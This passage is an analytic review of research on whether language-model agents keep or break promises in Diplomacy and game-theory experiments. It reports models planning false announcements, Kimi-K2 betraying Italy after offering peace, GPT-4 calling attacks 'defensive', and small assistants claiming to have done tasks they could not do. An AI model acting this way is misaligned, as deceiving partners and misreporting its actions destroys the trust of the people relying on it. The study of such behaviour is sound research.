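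Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. If a model writes a promised support order incorrectly and the retry fails, the unit holds and the promise isn't kept. Such errors could explain most of the failures only if support orders were invalid more often than other orders. Duffy and colleagues did find that support orders, which models rarely used, were frequently invalid.

The harness may have discouraged support for other powers. When a model writes its orders, it sees a list of its units' possible moves and of the ways they can support each other. The list leaves out support for other powers' units, and the prompt tells the model to work out those orders from the units next to its own. A model that only copied orders from the list would therefore break every promise to support another power. To keep such a promise to England, France has to write an order that is not on the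 list and name England's unit and its move correctly.

This problem could be large for Mistral-Small. Support made up 35% of its promises, but with the researchers' original prompts, 58.9% of its orders were holds. More forceful prompts cut holds to 24.1% of orders, but the researchers did not report whether they changed how often the model kept its promises.

Newer models may not support other players much either. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026), seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. In the control games, the player Chan studied most closely used 44.3% of its 228 orders to hold its position and 3.9%, or about nine orders, to support another player. It controlled the smallest and weakest state, which may have made it unusually cautious.

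A model could also lose track of a promise between the talks and the orders. The summary prompt tells the model that it won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so the summary must include anything important. If France's summary mentions "good relations with England" but leaves out the agreed support into Belgium, the model may have no record of that promise when it writes France's orders. It is unclear how often this happened, because the order prompt's template also has a space for the current round's messages.

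The models' instructions favour attack. The standard prompt includes instructions to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and the prompt for orders includes the line "Nothing else will do" about the goal of 18 supply centres. A model that attacks a neighbour after promising peace may be following these instructions more closely than its own messages. The model would still have chosen to attack, but the attack would reveal less about how it behaves without such pressure.

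The researchers could separate some of these causes by adding possible supports for other players to the list and repeating the count. If the rate of broken support promises fell sharply, the harness had caused most of them. They could also compare promises with the intentions in each model's summary. If a summary included a promised support but the model didn't order it, the model probably made a mistake. *Democratizing Diplomacy* links to the game data, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison.

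### Kimi-K2 and Italy

In one game, the harness is a poor explanation for the broken agreement. Kimi-K2, playing France, sent Italy an ultimatum in autumn 1906. It demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it offered to move a French army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. It threatened "war with a French boot on your throat" if Italy refused. The offer already favoured France, since Tuscany is next to Rome.

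Devstral-Small, playing Italy, did everything France asked, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. France wrote in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy, that moving the army to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, and that a fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea could support the attack.

Kimi-K2's diary correctly identifies its units' positions, the target and the support it needed, so the attack was not a mistyped order. The quoted entry does not show when Kimi-K2 decided to attack. It may have already planned the invasion when it offered peace in 1906, or it may have meant the offer and seen a better opportunity later. The entry also doesn't mention the agreement, so we can't tell whether Kimi-K2 considered its promise and decided to break it or had stopped considering it.

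The promise tracker would probably have missed this betrayal, because the invasion came a year and a half after the ultimatum. Unless France repeated its promise in 1908, there was no promise from that turn to compare with the attack. The published rates therefore leave out some deliberate betrayals and include some accidents.

Kimi-K2 behaved very differently against a stronger opponent. Playing Turkey, it agreed to give up Constantinople to Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, in return for a ceasefire, although it could still have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople, moved to capture Ankara, and had eliminated Turkey by autumn 1905. Kimi-K2 accepted defeat politely and passed on intelligence about Italy.

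The researchers did not track o3's promises, but they found a hint that negotiation restrained it. When the models played without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the harness's score, which adds up years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The lead could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as Kimi-K2 being better at negotiation, and the researchers don't report testing whether the two leads differ by more than chance.

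### What other studies measured

An earlier study, *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), recorded the information needed to check messages against plans but didn't use it that way. It changed the rules so that players earn points each year for supply centres they control but don't use to maintain units, which means they can all do well by disarming together. In every reply, the language model reasoned privately, then listed the orders it currently intended, then wrote its messages. Comparing the orders with the messages would have shown directly whether a message contradicted the plan behind it.

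Mukobi and colleagues left systematic analysis of the messages to later work. They measured the group's overall performance and how much a player could gain by exploiting the others. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better than a player choosing orders at random, and more rounds of messages were associated with higher group scores. But the agents were too trusting. They often disarmed while a neighbour was plainly preparing to attack, and they still believed its motives were peaceful after the attack began.

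One exchange shows why a promise tracker needs to follow the whole conversation. Austria told Turkey that it planned to move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria, and Austria agreed to go only to Serbia. A judge who compared only Austria's first message with its orders would find a broken promise, even though Turkey knew about the change before either player submitted orders.

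The researchers also ran games under the standard rules, in which GPT-4 was more devious. When it played England, France and Germany each offered it an alliance against the other. It wrote privately, "I'll play along with Germany for now", while preparing for a possible surprise attack. It also consistently described its aggressive moves to other players as "defensive". A count of broken promises would not include such a move if GPT-4 announced it accurately and then made it.

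The study of negotiation tactics by Li and colleagues has the opposite limitation. Its models wrote messages but submitted no orders, so it can't show whether their next moves would match what they said. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from human games, had three fairly small models each reply to the last message, and compared the replies with what people had written. All three models were poor at matching the way people share personal thoughts and offer reassurance. Further training on messages from successful human players brought the models' overall style closer to that of people, which may make them sound more like good players.

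A more direct test of the link between messages and moves is whether the messages help predict the orders. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 20,000 turns from games with negotiation. Giving the models the messages that a player had sent and received did little to improve their predictions. This could mean that messages carry little information about moves, but models this small may also have been unable to pick out the useful parts of a long conversation.

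Most 2026 research on newer models uses other games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare frontier models' private plans with their announcements in simpler repeated games. *Cooperate to Compete* uses a game closer to Diplomacy, in which four players make private, non-binding deals as they fight over a map. Players take turns, so they don't have to write orders that fit a partner's secret move, and they support each other simply by sending troops. These rules should leave fewer ways to break a deal by accident than in Diplomacy.

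A pool of six models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, kept 70.2% of its agreements in that game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7%. These models broke their agreements at a lower rate than the four models in Diplomacy broke their promises, but the games and counting methods differ too much for this to show that newer models are more reliable.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model, but it also deceived its partners more often. The researchers used the models' private reasoning to identify deceptive messages, and found them in 31.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the whole pool of models.

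## Are broken announcements planned in advance, or do they come from error?

Diplomacy records rarely show whether a broken promise was false from the start, because they seldom include the agent's plan at the moment it made the promise. This is easier to determine in simpler games, where researchers can ask an agent for a private plan, then a public announcement, then an action, each chosen from a short list. A program can then compare the three without interpreting any messages.

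### A plan, an announcement and an action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play six games of this kind. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each group played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every set-up 20 times, so five copies of one model produced 1,000 plans, 1,000 announcements and 1,000 actions in each game.

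At the start of a round, each agent privately writes what it intends to do, what it will tell the others and how it will react to their announcements. The agents then announce their actions one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements. Once all the announcements are visible, each agent secretly chooses its real action. After the round, the agents learn what everyone did and earned, and rate their trust in each of the others from one to five. These ratings become part of the prompt for the next round's plan.

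| Plan and announcement | Announcement and action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The agent was sincere and kept its word |
| Different | Different | The agent sent an insincere message and broke its word |
| Same | Different | The agent changed its plan or failed to carry it out |
| Different | Same | The agent sent an insincere message but then did what it had announced |

The researchers measure how many of the broken announcements were already insincere:

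$$\text{share planned} = \frac{\text{rounds with } m \neq p \text{ and } a \neq m}{\text{rounds with } a \neq m}$$

Here $p$ is the planned action, $m$ the announced action and $a$ the final action. In games with only two actions, an agent that meets both conditions in the numerator must have carried out its plan. In games with six, it could plan 5, announce 2 and choose 3, and still meet both conditions. Shi and colleagues say they don't count such cases as planned, but their formula would include them.

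The protocol isolates insincere messages, but it doesn't distinguish a change of plan from failed execution, because the agents don't write a second plan after hearing the announcements. They also can't send a correction, so any change of plan goes uncorrected. The agents rarely make impossible promises, because they choose from a list of valid actions.

### Five diners and one bill

In the diner's dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. Each diner's payoff is their own enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill.

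| Orders | Payoff with an expensive dish | Payoff with a cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| All five cheap | – | 3.00 |
| One expensive, four cheap | 6.80 | 1.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | 3.20 | −1.80 |
| All five expensive | 2.00 | – |

A diner who switches from a cheap dish to an expensive one gains $5 of enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only $1.20 of that, so switching leaves the diner $3.80 better off whatever the others order. If all five diners switch, each ends up with $2 instead of $3. A selfish diner would like the others to order cheap dishes, and might announce a cheap order to encourage them.

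GPT-5.2 behaved like this selfish diner. In groups of its own copies, it broke 96.7% of its announcements, and it had nearly always planned in advance to break them. The lies gained it nothing, because every copy ordered the expensive dish and earned exactly $2.

Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements, but in the opposite direction. Its agents announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned an average of $2.99. Their plans nearly always included the false announcement, even though each agent could have gained $3.80 by ordering what it had announced, so a planned lie is not always an attempt to exploit others.

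Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in each later round. Its payoff stayed at about $2, so it was still ordering the expensive dish, but it had mostly stopped announcing that it wouldn't.

### How many of the breaks were in the plan?

The table combines the six games for groups made up of a single model, giving each game equal weight.

| Model | Announcements broken | Lowest game | Highest game | Share of breaks already planned |
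|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 15% | 97% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 62% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 10% | 99% | 93% |

Across all three models, 79% of broken announcements were planned in advance. The share was above 90% in the cases where models broke announcements most often, such as GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma. Llama raises the overall figure because it broke the most announcements and planned nearly all of those breaks.

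Shi and colleagues write that the same model's rate of broken promises ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's rate still varies by more than 60 percentage points between games, so a single rate would not describe any of them well.

Claude's 0% comes from the weakest-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that promises full effort and gives less lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. All five Claude agents promised full effort in every round and gave it.

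In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 29.2% of its announcements but had planned only 4.5% of those breaks. A volunteer earns nothing. An agent that doesn't volunteer earns $1 if someone else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. An agent that sincerely offers to volunteer and then hears someone else offer can gain $1 by backing out, but if everyone who offered backs out, everyone loses $5. GPT-5.2's average payoff of −$0.73 implies that nobody volunteered in roughly 15% to 26% of rounds.

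In these cases, the agents seem to have changed their plans without correcting their announcements, although some changes may have been less sudden than they appear. The planning prompt has each agent describe how it will react to the others, so an agent could have written that it would volunteer unless someone else offered. The comparison uses only the single action the agent planned, so backing out after someone else offered would count as unplanned.

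In 18.4% of rounds in this game, GPT-5.2 also planned one action, announced the other, and then did what it had announced.

### When different models play together

The researchers also placed one or two agents of one model among copies of another. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first averaged $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02, while they averaged $2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both earned about $2.

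Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats them as commitments and orders a cheap dish when the others say they will. Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

Their detailed results don't fit this explanation well. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% of rounds with Claude. GPT-5.2 broke 79% of its announcements, so it usually announced that it would order cheap. Claude broke only 14%, so it usually announced that it would order expensive. If Llama had relied on these announcements, it should have ordered cheap more often with GPT-5.2 than with Claude, but it did the opposite. Llama may simply order cheap fairly often whatever the others announce, as it did in its own groups. Researchers could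 test this by changing only the others' announcements.

One agent can also earn more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, each agent chooses whether to go to a bar or stay at home. Going pays $10 if fewer than half of the agents go and costs $5 otherwise, while staying at home pays nothing. A single Claude agent playing with four Llama agents averaged $7.40, while the Llama agents averaged about $0.04. Claude's visits to the bar cost the Llama agents nothing because they mostly stayed at home.

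### Does the written plan drive the action?

The plan is text that the model was prompted to write. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the computation behind the action, and call their measure self-reported. The prompts may also have raised the share of planned lies. The first prompt has the agent state what it will do and then, separately, what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. Later prompts show the agent its plan again, both before it makes its announcement and before it acts.

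An agent that rereads its plan and follows it is still acting on the plan. But it might never have planned a lie if it hadn't been prompted to write a plan and then shown it again, so the 79% figure may not apply to agents without these prompts. To test how much the plan matters, researchers could hide it before the final choice, or replace it with the opposite plan, and see whether the action changes.

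A poker experiment suggests that written decisions are more reliable than written reasons. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three models play Texas Hold'em and compared their stated decisions with their moves. When the models wrote their decision on a separate, labelled line, the move contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. For two of the models, Wang also had a program look for the decision in the free text, and the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%. The program often picked up a move that the model had mentioned but not chosen.

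Wang then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to estimate its chance of winning and the chance it needed to justify staying in, restate a rule for choosing a move, and apply it. In one case, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. The rule called for raising the bet, but the model decided only to match the current one because its hand seemed weak. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, the model wrote down the right rule and reasonable estimates but drew the wrong conclusion.

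The action an agent names in its private plan is therefore fairly good evidence of what it is about to do, but the reasons it gives are weaker evidence of why. A plan is also weaker evidence when more time passes before the agent acts. The poker models wrote the decision and the move in the same reply, while a Diplomacy agent may receive a dozen messages between writing its plan and submitting its orders.

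### Announcements the agent did not choose

In an earlier experiment by much the same team, the agents could not plan a false announcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned each agent an announcement, told it what the others had announced and asked for its real action. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played single rounds of the same six games in groups of three to five. The experiment covered every relevant combination of announcements and used each model's most common answer out of five.

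The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. This sounds high, but an agent that never looked at its own announcement would do so even more often. Three of the games offer two actions and the other three offer six, and the researchers assigned each action equally often. Such an agent would break its announcement half the time in the first three games and five-sixths of the time in the others:

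$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{6}\right) \approx 66.7\%$$

GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were within three percentage points of it. The announcement seems to have had little or no effect on these models' moves. The 56.6% is a poor estimate of how often models would break promises they chose themselves, because many of the assigned announcements were ones no sensible player would make.

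The researchers sorted the departures by who would gain if everyone else did as announced. When an agent could gain without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time. When it could gain only by harming the group, it did so 38.4% of the time. It helped the group without gaining anything itself in 27.7% of the cases where it could, and took an action that helped neither itself nor the group in 19.3%.

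Some of these broken announcements would have helped everyone. In one fishing game, a lake collapses and nobody earns anything if three people catch more than nine fish in total. The agent has announced two fish and the others have announced four each, so the lake will collapse if all three keep their word. By catching only one fish, the agent saves the lake and earns something too.

The rate depended mostly on the game and the model, and group size made almost no difference. In groups of three, the rate averaged about 35% in the volunteer's dilemma and 70% in El Farol. Across all the games, it ranged from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

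Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced every time in El Farol groups of three and four. If it had simply ignored its announcements, it would have broken them only half the time, so that can't be the explanation. The model may have expected the other players to react to its announcement, although the game gave them no chance to.

GPT-5.1 also judged whether the models' written reasoning showed awareness of breaking an announcement. In 49.6% of 20,428 cases, the reasoning showed no awareness of the announcement. In 16.3%, the model openly acknowledged the break or reasoned strategically about it. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models were pursuing points without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt included the announcement and asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have taken the promise into account without mentioning it.

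This design tests only the final decision to keep or break an announcement. The agent didn't write the announcement, so it can't have sent an insincere message. The results therefore don't conflict with the high share of planned lies in *When Agents Lie*, where agents were prompted to plan what they would say.

One example looks like failed execution. Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish, argued that keeping this promise was the best choice, and then caught five.

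### Errors with nobody to deceive

Two experiments outside competitive negotiation show that models often fail to do what they announced even when they have nothing to gain, so we can't take a broken promise in Diplomacy as a sign of strategy.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an assistant cannot keep. If a user asks for a reminder tomorrow, the assistant may agree even though it will not run again until the user sends another message. A program can detect this kind of impossible promise from the reply and a list of the assistant's tools, without waiting to see what happens.

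The researchers gave four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests for things such as reminders and callbacks. Without tools, the models failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something it couldn't do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. The newer and much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies. It mostly told users that it couldn't help or explained how to do the task themselves.

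The 45.9% failure rate depends on the choice of requests. Among requests adapted from real commands to voice assistants, 26.2% of replies failed, compared with 51.7% for requests that the researchers wrote from templates. The automatic checker, which used GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, also wrongly marked some replies as failures. After allowing for these errors, Tang and colleagues put the overall rate at 31.5% or more.

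Some of the failures were due to missing information. When the prompt included the fact that the models couldn't act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. The remaining failures are harder to attribute to missing information, because the models promised these actions even though the prompt ruled them out.

The same experiment isolates one form of failed execution. Models with a scheduling tool could keep a promise to send a reminder only by using the tool in the same reply. They failed to take such a step for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. A Diplomacy agent makes a similar mistake when it agrees to support an ally and then leaves the support out of its orders.

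Longer games give agents more time to lose track of their plans. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models play Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns, against the game's built-in opponents. The models keep a diary of concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. The researchers took 142 of these plans from 13 games and checked whether the models carried out each one within ten turns, giving half credit for partial execution.

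Scores ranged from 48.2% to 65.8% across the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, but there were too few plans to rank the models reliably. For all plans together, the score was 40.8% after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. The models therefore carried out some plans late, but most plans unfinished after ten turns were still unfinished after twenty.

The diary was private, so the models had nobody to mislead. But the score doesn't distinguish failing to carry out a plan from sensibly changing it, such as when a model decides not to found a city because an enemy has arrived. One unexecuted plan was to check the players' progress towards victory. This takes a single query, so the model probably forgot or neglected it. The instructions also told the models to make this check every 20 turns, but they made it only every 30 to 75.

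These scores are not comparable with the promise rates from Diplomacy, but they show that models can fail to carry out many of their stated plans without intending to deceive anyone.

### Which remedies work?

Tang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce failed promises. The first told the model what it could and couldn't do after its reply. The second also instructed it to use the right tool immediately or say that it couldn't help. The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in the four small models' failure rate and in how often they refused requests they could have carried out.

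| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Unnecessary refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the model can do | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Add instructions for using tools | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite the reply | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Checking and rewriting worked best, but it made the words match the actions by withdrawing promises rather than getting the models to use the scheduler. CICERO's filters had the same limit. A similar check for impossible promises should be easier in Diplomacy than in ordinary conversation, because a program can test whether an announced order is legal.

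Instructions can also make a model's decisions follow its reasoning more often. When Wang told Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply its poker rule mechanically, without adding doubts about the strength of its hand, the share of decisions that contradicted its own rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. A similar instruction might help a Diplomacy agent that remembers its promise but then finds reasons not to issue the matching order. It wouldn't help one that has forgotten the promise.

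To keep agents from forgetting their plans, Andrews and colleagues suggest giving them a lasting list of their commitments and reminding them to check important information, but they haven't tested either idea. In Diplomacy, researchers could show an agent its outstanding promises just before it writes its orders and ask it to keep or withdraw each one. Forgetting was probably a common cause of broken promises if the agent then kept many more of them, and a much less likely explanation if it still broke them.

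## Why does inconsistency cost an agent its partners' trust?

A player who relies on someone else's announcement is making a bet. Suppose Germany tells England that it will support an English army into Belgium. If the support arrives, England gains $g$ compared with playing safe. If it doesn't, England loses $l$, because it could have used the army to defend. When the chance of follow-through is $p$, relying on Germany pays if

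$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With $g = 1$ and $l = 2$, the threshold is 2/3. The four language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* gave promised support only 24% to 34% of the time, well below that threshold. At 34%, England would lose about one point on average each time it relied on the promise. It should rely on the promise only if the possible gain were about twice the possible loss.

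The formula doesn't include the reason a partner fails to follow through. One partner might lie 40% of the time, another might change its plan that often, and a third might write the wrong order that often. All three follow through 60% of the time, so England shouldn't rely on any of them this turn. The cause can affect the size of the loss, but only through the orders the partner submits. A traitor may also attack, for example, while a careless ally's unit merely holds.

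The reason an ally broke a promise matters more on later turns because it affects what England can do next. A reminder just before the deadline may help a forgetful ally, and a late request for confirmation may reveal a change of plan. Neither is much use against a liar, who is most likely to break a promise when England is most exposed.

England usually can't see why a promise was broken, so a single failure can end its reliance on a partner. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that Germany is reliable and keeps 90% of its promises, and a 20% chance that Germany is unreliable and keeps 30%. The overall chance that Germany follows through is then 78%, which is above the threshold for relying on it. After one broken promise, the chance that Germany is reliable falls to 36%, and the chance that it follows through next time falls to 52%. England should now play safe, even if the failure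 was an honest mistake. One kept promise would raise the chance of follow-through to 68%, barely enough for England to rely on Germany again.

### When is a promise believable?

England can also ask whether Germany has a reason to tell the truth. Messages in Diplomacy are non-binding cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that they can still be informative, because people act on them and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

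They describe two properties that make a statement of intention believable. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said. Suppose two friends want to eat together and one says, "I'm going to the second restaurant." This statement has both properties, because the speaker gains nothing by misleading the friend and will want to go to the second restaurant if the friend does.

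Other statements have only one of them. In the stag hunt, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and hunting rabbits. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first and Calliope's second.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best by keeping her word, so the statement is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to hunt stag, which earns Artemis 8 instead of 7. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, concludes that an agreement to hunt stag therefore gives no information about what the hunters will do. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking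 would help anyway. By hunting stag instead of rabbits, Calliope gains 1 if Artemis keeps her word and loses 7 if not, so it benefits her only if the probability that Artemis keeps her word is above 7/8.

In Diplomacy, a request for support can be both self-committing and self-signaling. If Germany asks England to support its fleet into Sweden, it implies that the fleet will go there. Once England gives the support, Germany usually does best by making the move. If Germany were planning to go to Denmark instead, it would have little reason to ask, because the support would be useless. The request is less believable if Germany could attack Norway, because Germany would then want England to expect a move to Sweden whatever it planned. This is Aumann's objection. If attacking Norway is also worth more to Germany than taking Sweden with English help, the request isn't self-committing either.

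A promise of non-aggression is harder to believe. France wants Italy to trust the promise whether or not France plans to attack, so the promise is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing either, because if Italy believes it and moves its armies away, France has more reason to attack. The language models still kept promises of neutrality much more often than promises of support, but promises of support are harder to keep by chance.

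Future turns can give France a reason to keep its word. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms that each offer to limit production as long as the other does. Each firm wants its offer accepted even if it plans to cheat. Farrell and Rabin note that the offer would become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheater worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

### Do people believe promises that could be self-serving?

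Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection with students in Barcelona. In each pair, one player wrote down an intended choice for the other to read, and then both chose. One version had the same ratio of gain to loss as the England and Germany example. A player gained 10 pesetas by relying on a partner who cooperated and lost 20 by relying on one who didn't, so the threshold was again 2/3.

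In that version, senders announced the cooperative choice 112 times out of 120 and followed through on 107 of those announcements, or 96%. Receivers relied on the announcement 104 times. When nobody could send messages, players made the cooperative choice 40% of the time. In a riskier version with a threshold of 7/8, senders followed through on 79 of 89 such announcements, or 89%, so relying on them was only slightly better than ignoring them.

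The students were mostly willing to break a written promise when they gained by it. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, 71 senders announced cooperation but only seven cooperated. Receivers mostly ignored the announcements.

The order of choosing and writing also mattered. When senders had to choose before writing their message, only 57% of those who announced cooperation had chosen it, well below the 86% needed in that version of the game. Some groups cooperated almost every time and others hardly at all. Charness suggests that this order made the sender's self-interest more obvious. CICERO also chose a plan before writing each message, although it could still change the plan afterwards.

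Other experiments give Aumann more support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans. According to Charness, players in that experiment cooperated only half the time even when both had announced cooperation. Pairs in Barcelona played with the same payoffs but only one player sending messages, and they reached the cooperative outcome 84% of the time. The studies also used different groups of students, so the difference may not come from the number of senders.

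### Agents that keep, break and punish agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied the harm done by broken agreements over a whole game of Diplomacy. They started with agents that had learned to play without messages, first by imitating people and then by practising. They gave these agents a simple way to make agreements, or contracts, about the next turn. The agents exchanged formal proposals instead of ordinary language, so they could not misunderstand what they had promised.

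The researchers tested two kinds of contract. A peace contract bars each player from attacking the other's units and supply centres, or helping anyone else to do so. The other kind specifies every order that both players will give. Each agent can propose one contract of this second kind to each other player. It then chooses one of those on offer, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

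To find contracts that both sides might accept, the agents simulate the next turn and look for the largest value of

$$(d_i - d_i^0)(d_j - d_j^0)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ are their chances without it. A deal that adds three percentage points to each player's chances scores higher than a deal that adds five points for one player and one point for the other, because $3 \times 3$ is more than $5 \times 1$.

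When contracts were binding, agents that could make contracts covering full sets of orders won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. Agents that could make peace contracts won up to 56% more often than silent ones. The researchers then let agents break their contracts and compared several types of agent.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract |
| Simple Deviator | Agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as if it hadn't |
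| Conditional Deviator | Agrees, then looks for its best orders on the assumption that its partner will comply |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but makes no more deals with a player who has broken one with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts, but tries to reduce the winning chances of a player who has broken one with it |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking them looks profitable enough, then acts like a Conditional Deviator |

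Against Baseline Negotiators, the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as its opponents. Even the Simple Deviator did significantly better than the Baseline Negotiators, although it didn't try to exploit their trust. It ignored its agreements, much as a language model might after forgetting a promise, while its opponents kept theirs.

By punishing broken contracts, Binary Negotiators either beat Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced their advantage. Sanctioning Agents did even better, and won much more often than the deviators when the deviators were outnumbered. After another agent breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent spends the rest of the game choosing orders that maximise $V_i - V_j$, its own chance of winning minus the offender's.

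These agents react only to the orders, so they would punish an accidental breach as severely as a deliberate one. If an otherwise honest agent broke 1% of its contracts by accident, it would have about a 40% chance of breaking at least one in 50 contracts with the same partner. A Sanctioning Agent would then work against it for the rest of the game, though human partners may be more forgiving.

The researchers used the Learned Deviator to test whether a more patient cheat could avoid punishment. It breaks a contract only when the immediate gain is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned both thresholds to maximise its performance against six Sanctioning Agents, running over 40,000 games for each setting. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its contracts that specified every order, and won only 1.7% and 1.0%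 more often than the Sanctioning Agents, respectively.

When it did break its word, it usually did so late in the game. In games with peace contracts, the first break came on turn 82 on average, and the games in which this happened lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but this doesn't mean that betrayal caused the wins, because it waited until it was already in a strong position. A partner who had seen it keep hundreds of contracts might be misled into thinking it was nearly 100% likely to keep its word on the very turn it attacked.

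CICERO's planner had no comparable estimate of how well a betrayed partner could retaliate.

Punishment may not last if agents keep learning, because a Sanctioning Agent lowers its own chances in the game when it hurts an offender. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of these agents was close to stable but not fully stable, and some might do better if they stopped punishing or broke contracts themselves. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, could make honesty more stable.

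### How a confused message loses an ally

An agent can lose its partners' trust before it breaks any agreement. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted CICERO's messages to be grounded, meaning they fit the earlier conversation, the state of the game and the agent's goals. They write that a person who receives an ungrounded message might cooperate with someone else or ask for an explanation, which is hard for the agent to give and may lead to more mistakes.

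The second danger is greater in a game with seven players. If England could gain $v$ by working with France instead, Germany's offer has to beat that as well, and the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{l+v}{g+l}$$

With $g = 1$, $l = 2$ and $v = 0.4$, England needs an 80% chance of follow-through instead of 67%. A confused message might lower England's estimate from 85% to 75%, and England would then turn to France even if Germany's orders would have been right.

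Bakhtin and colleagues give this account as a reason for their filters, but they did not measure how many allies CICERO lost this way. The account fits the later games, in which people suspected far more of CICERO's messages than its broken commitments could explain, though distrust of machines may also have contributed.

### Do messages make language models more predictable?

A partner's record is more useful if the partner behaves steadily. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages make language models steadier. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a simple game with two actions. In half of the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and the researchers described each one in six ways, such as a business deal or a social situation.

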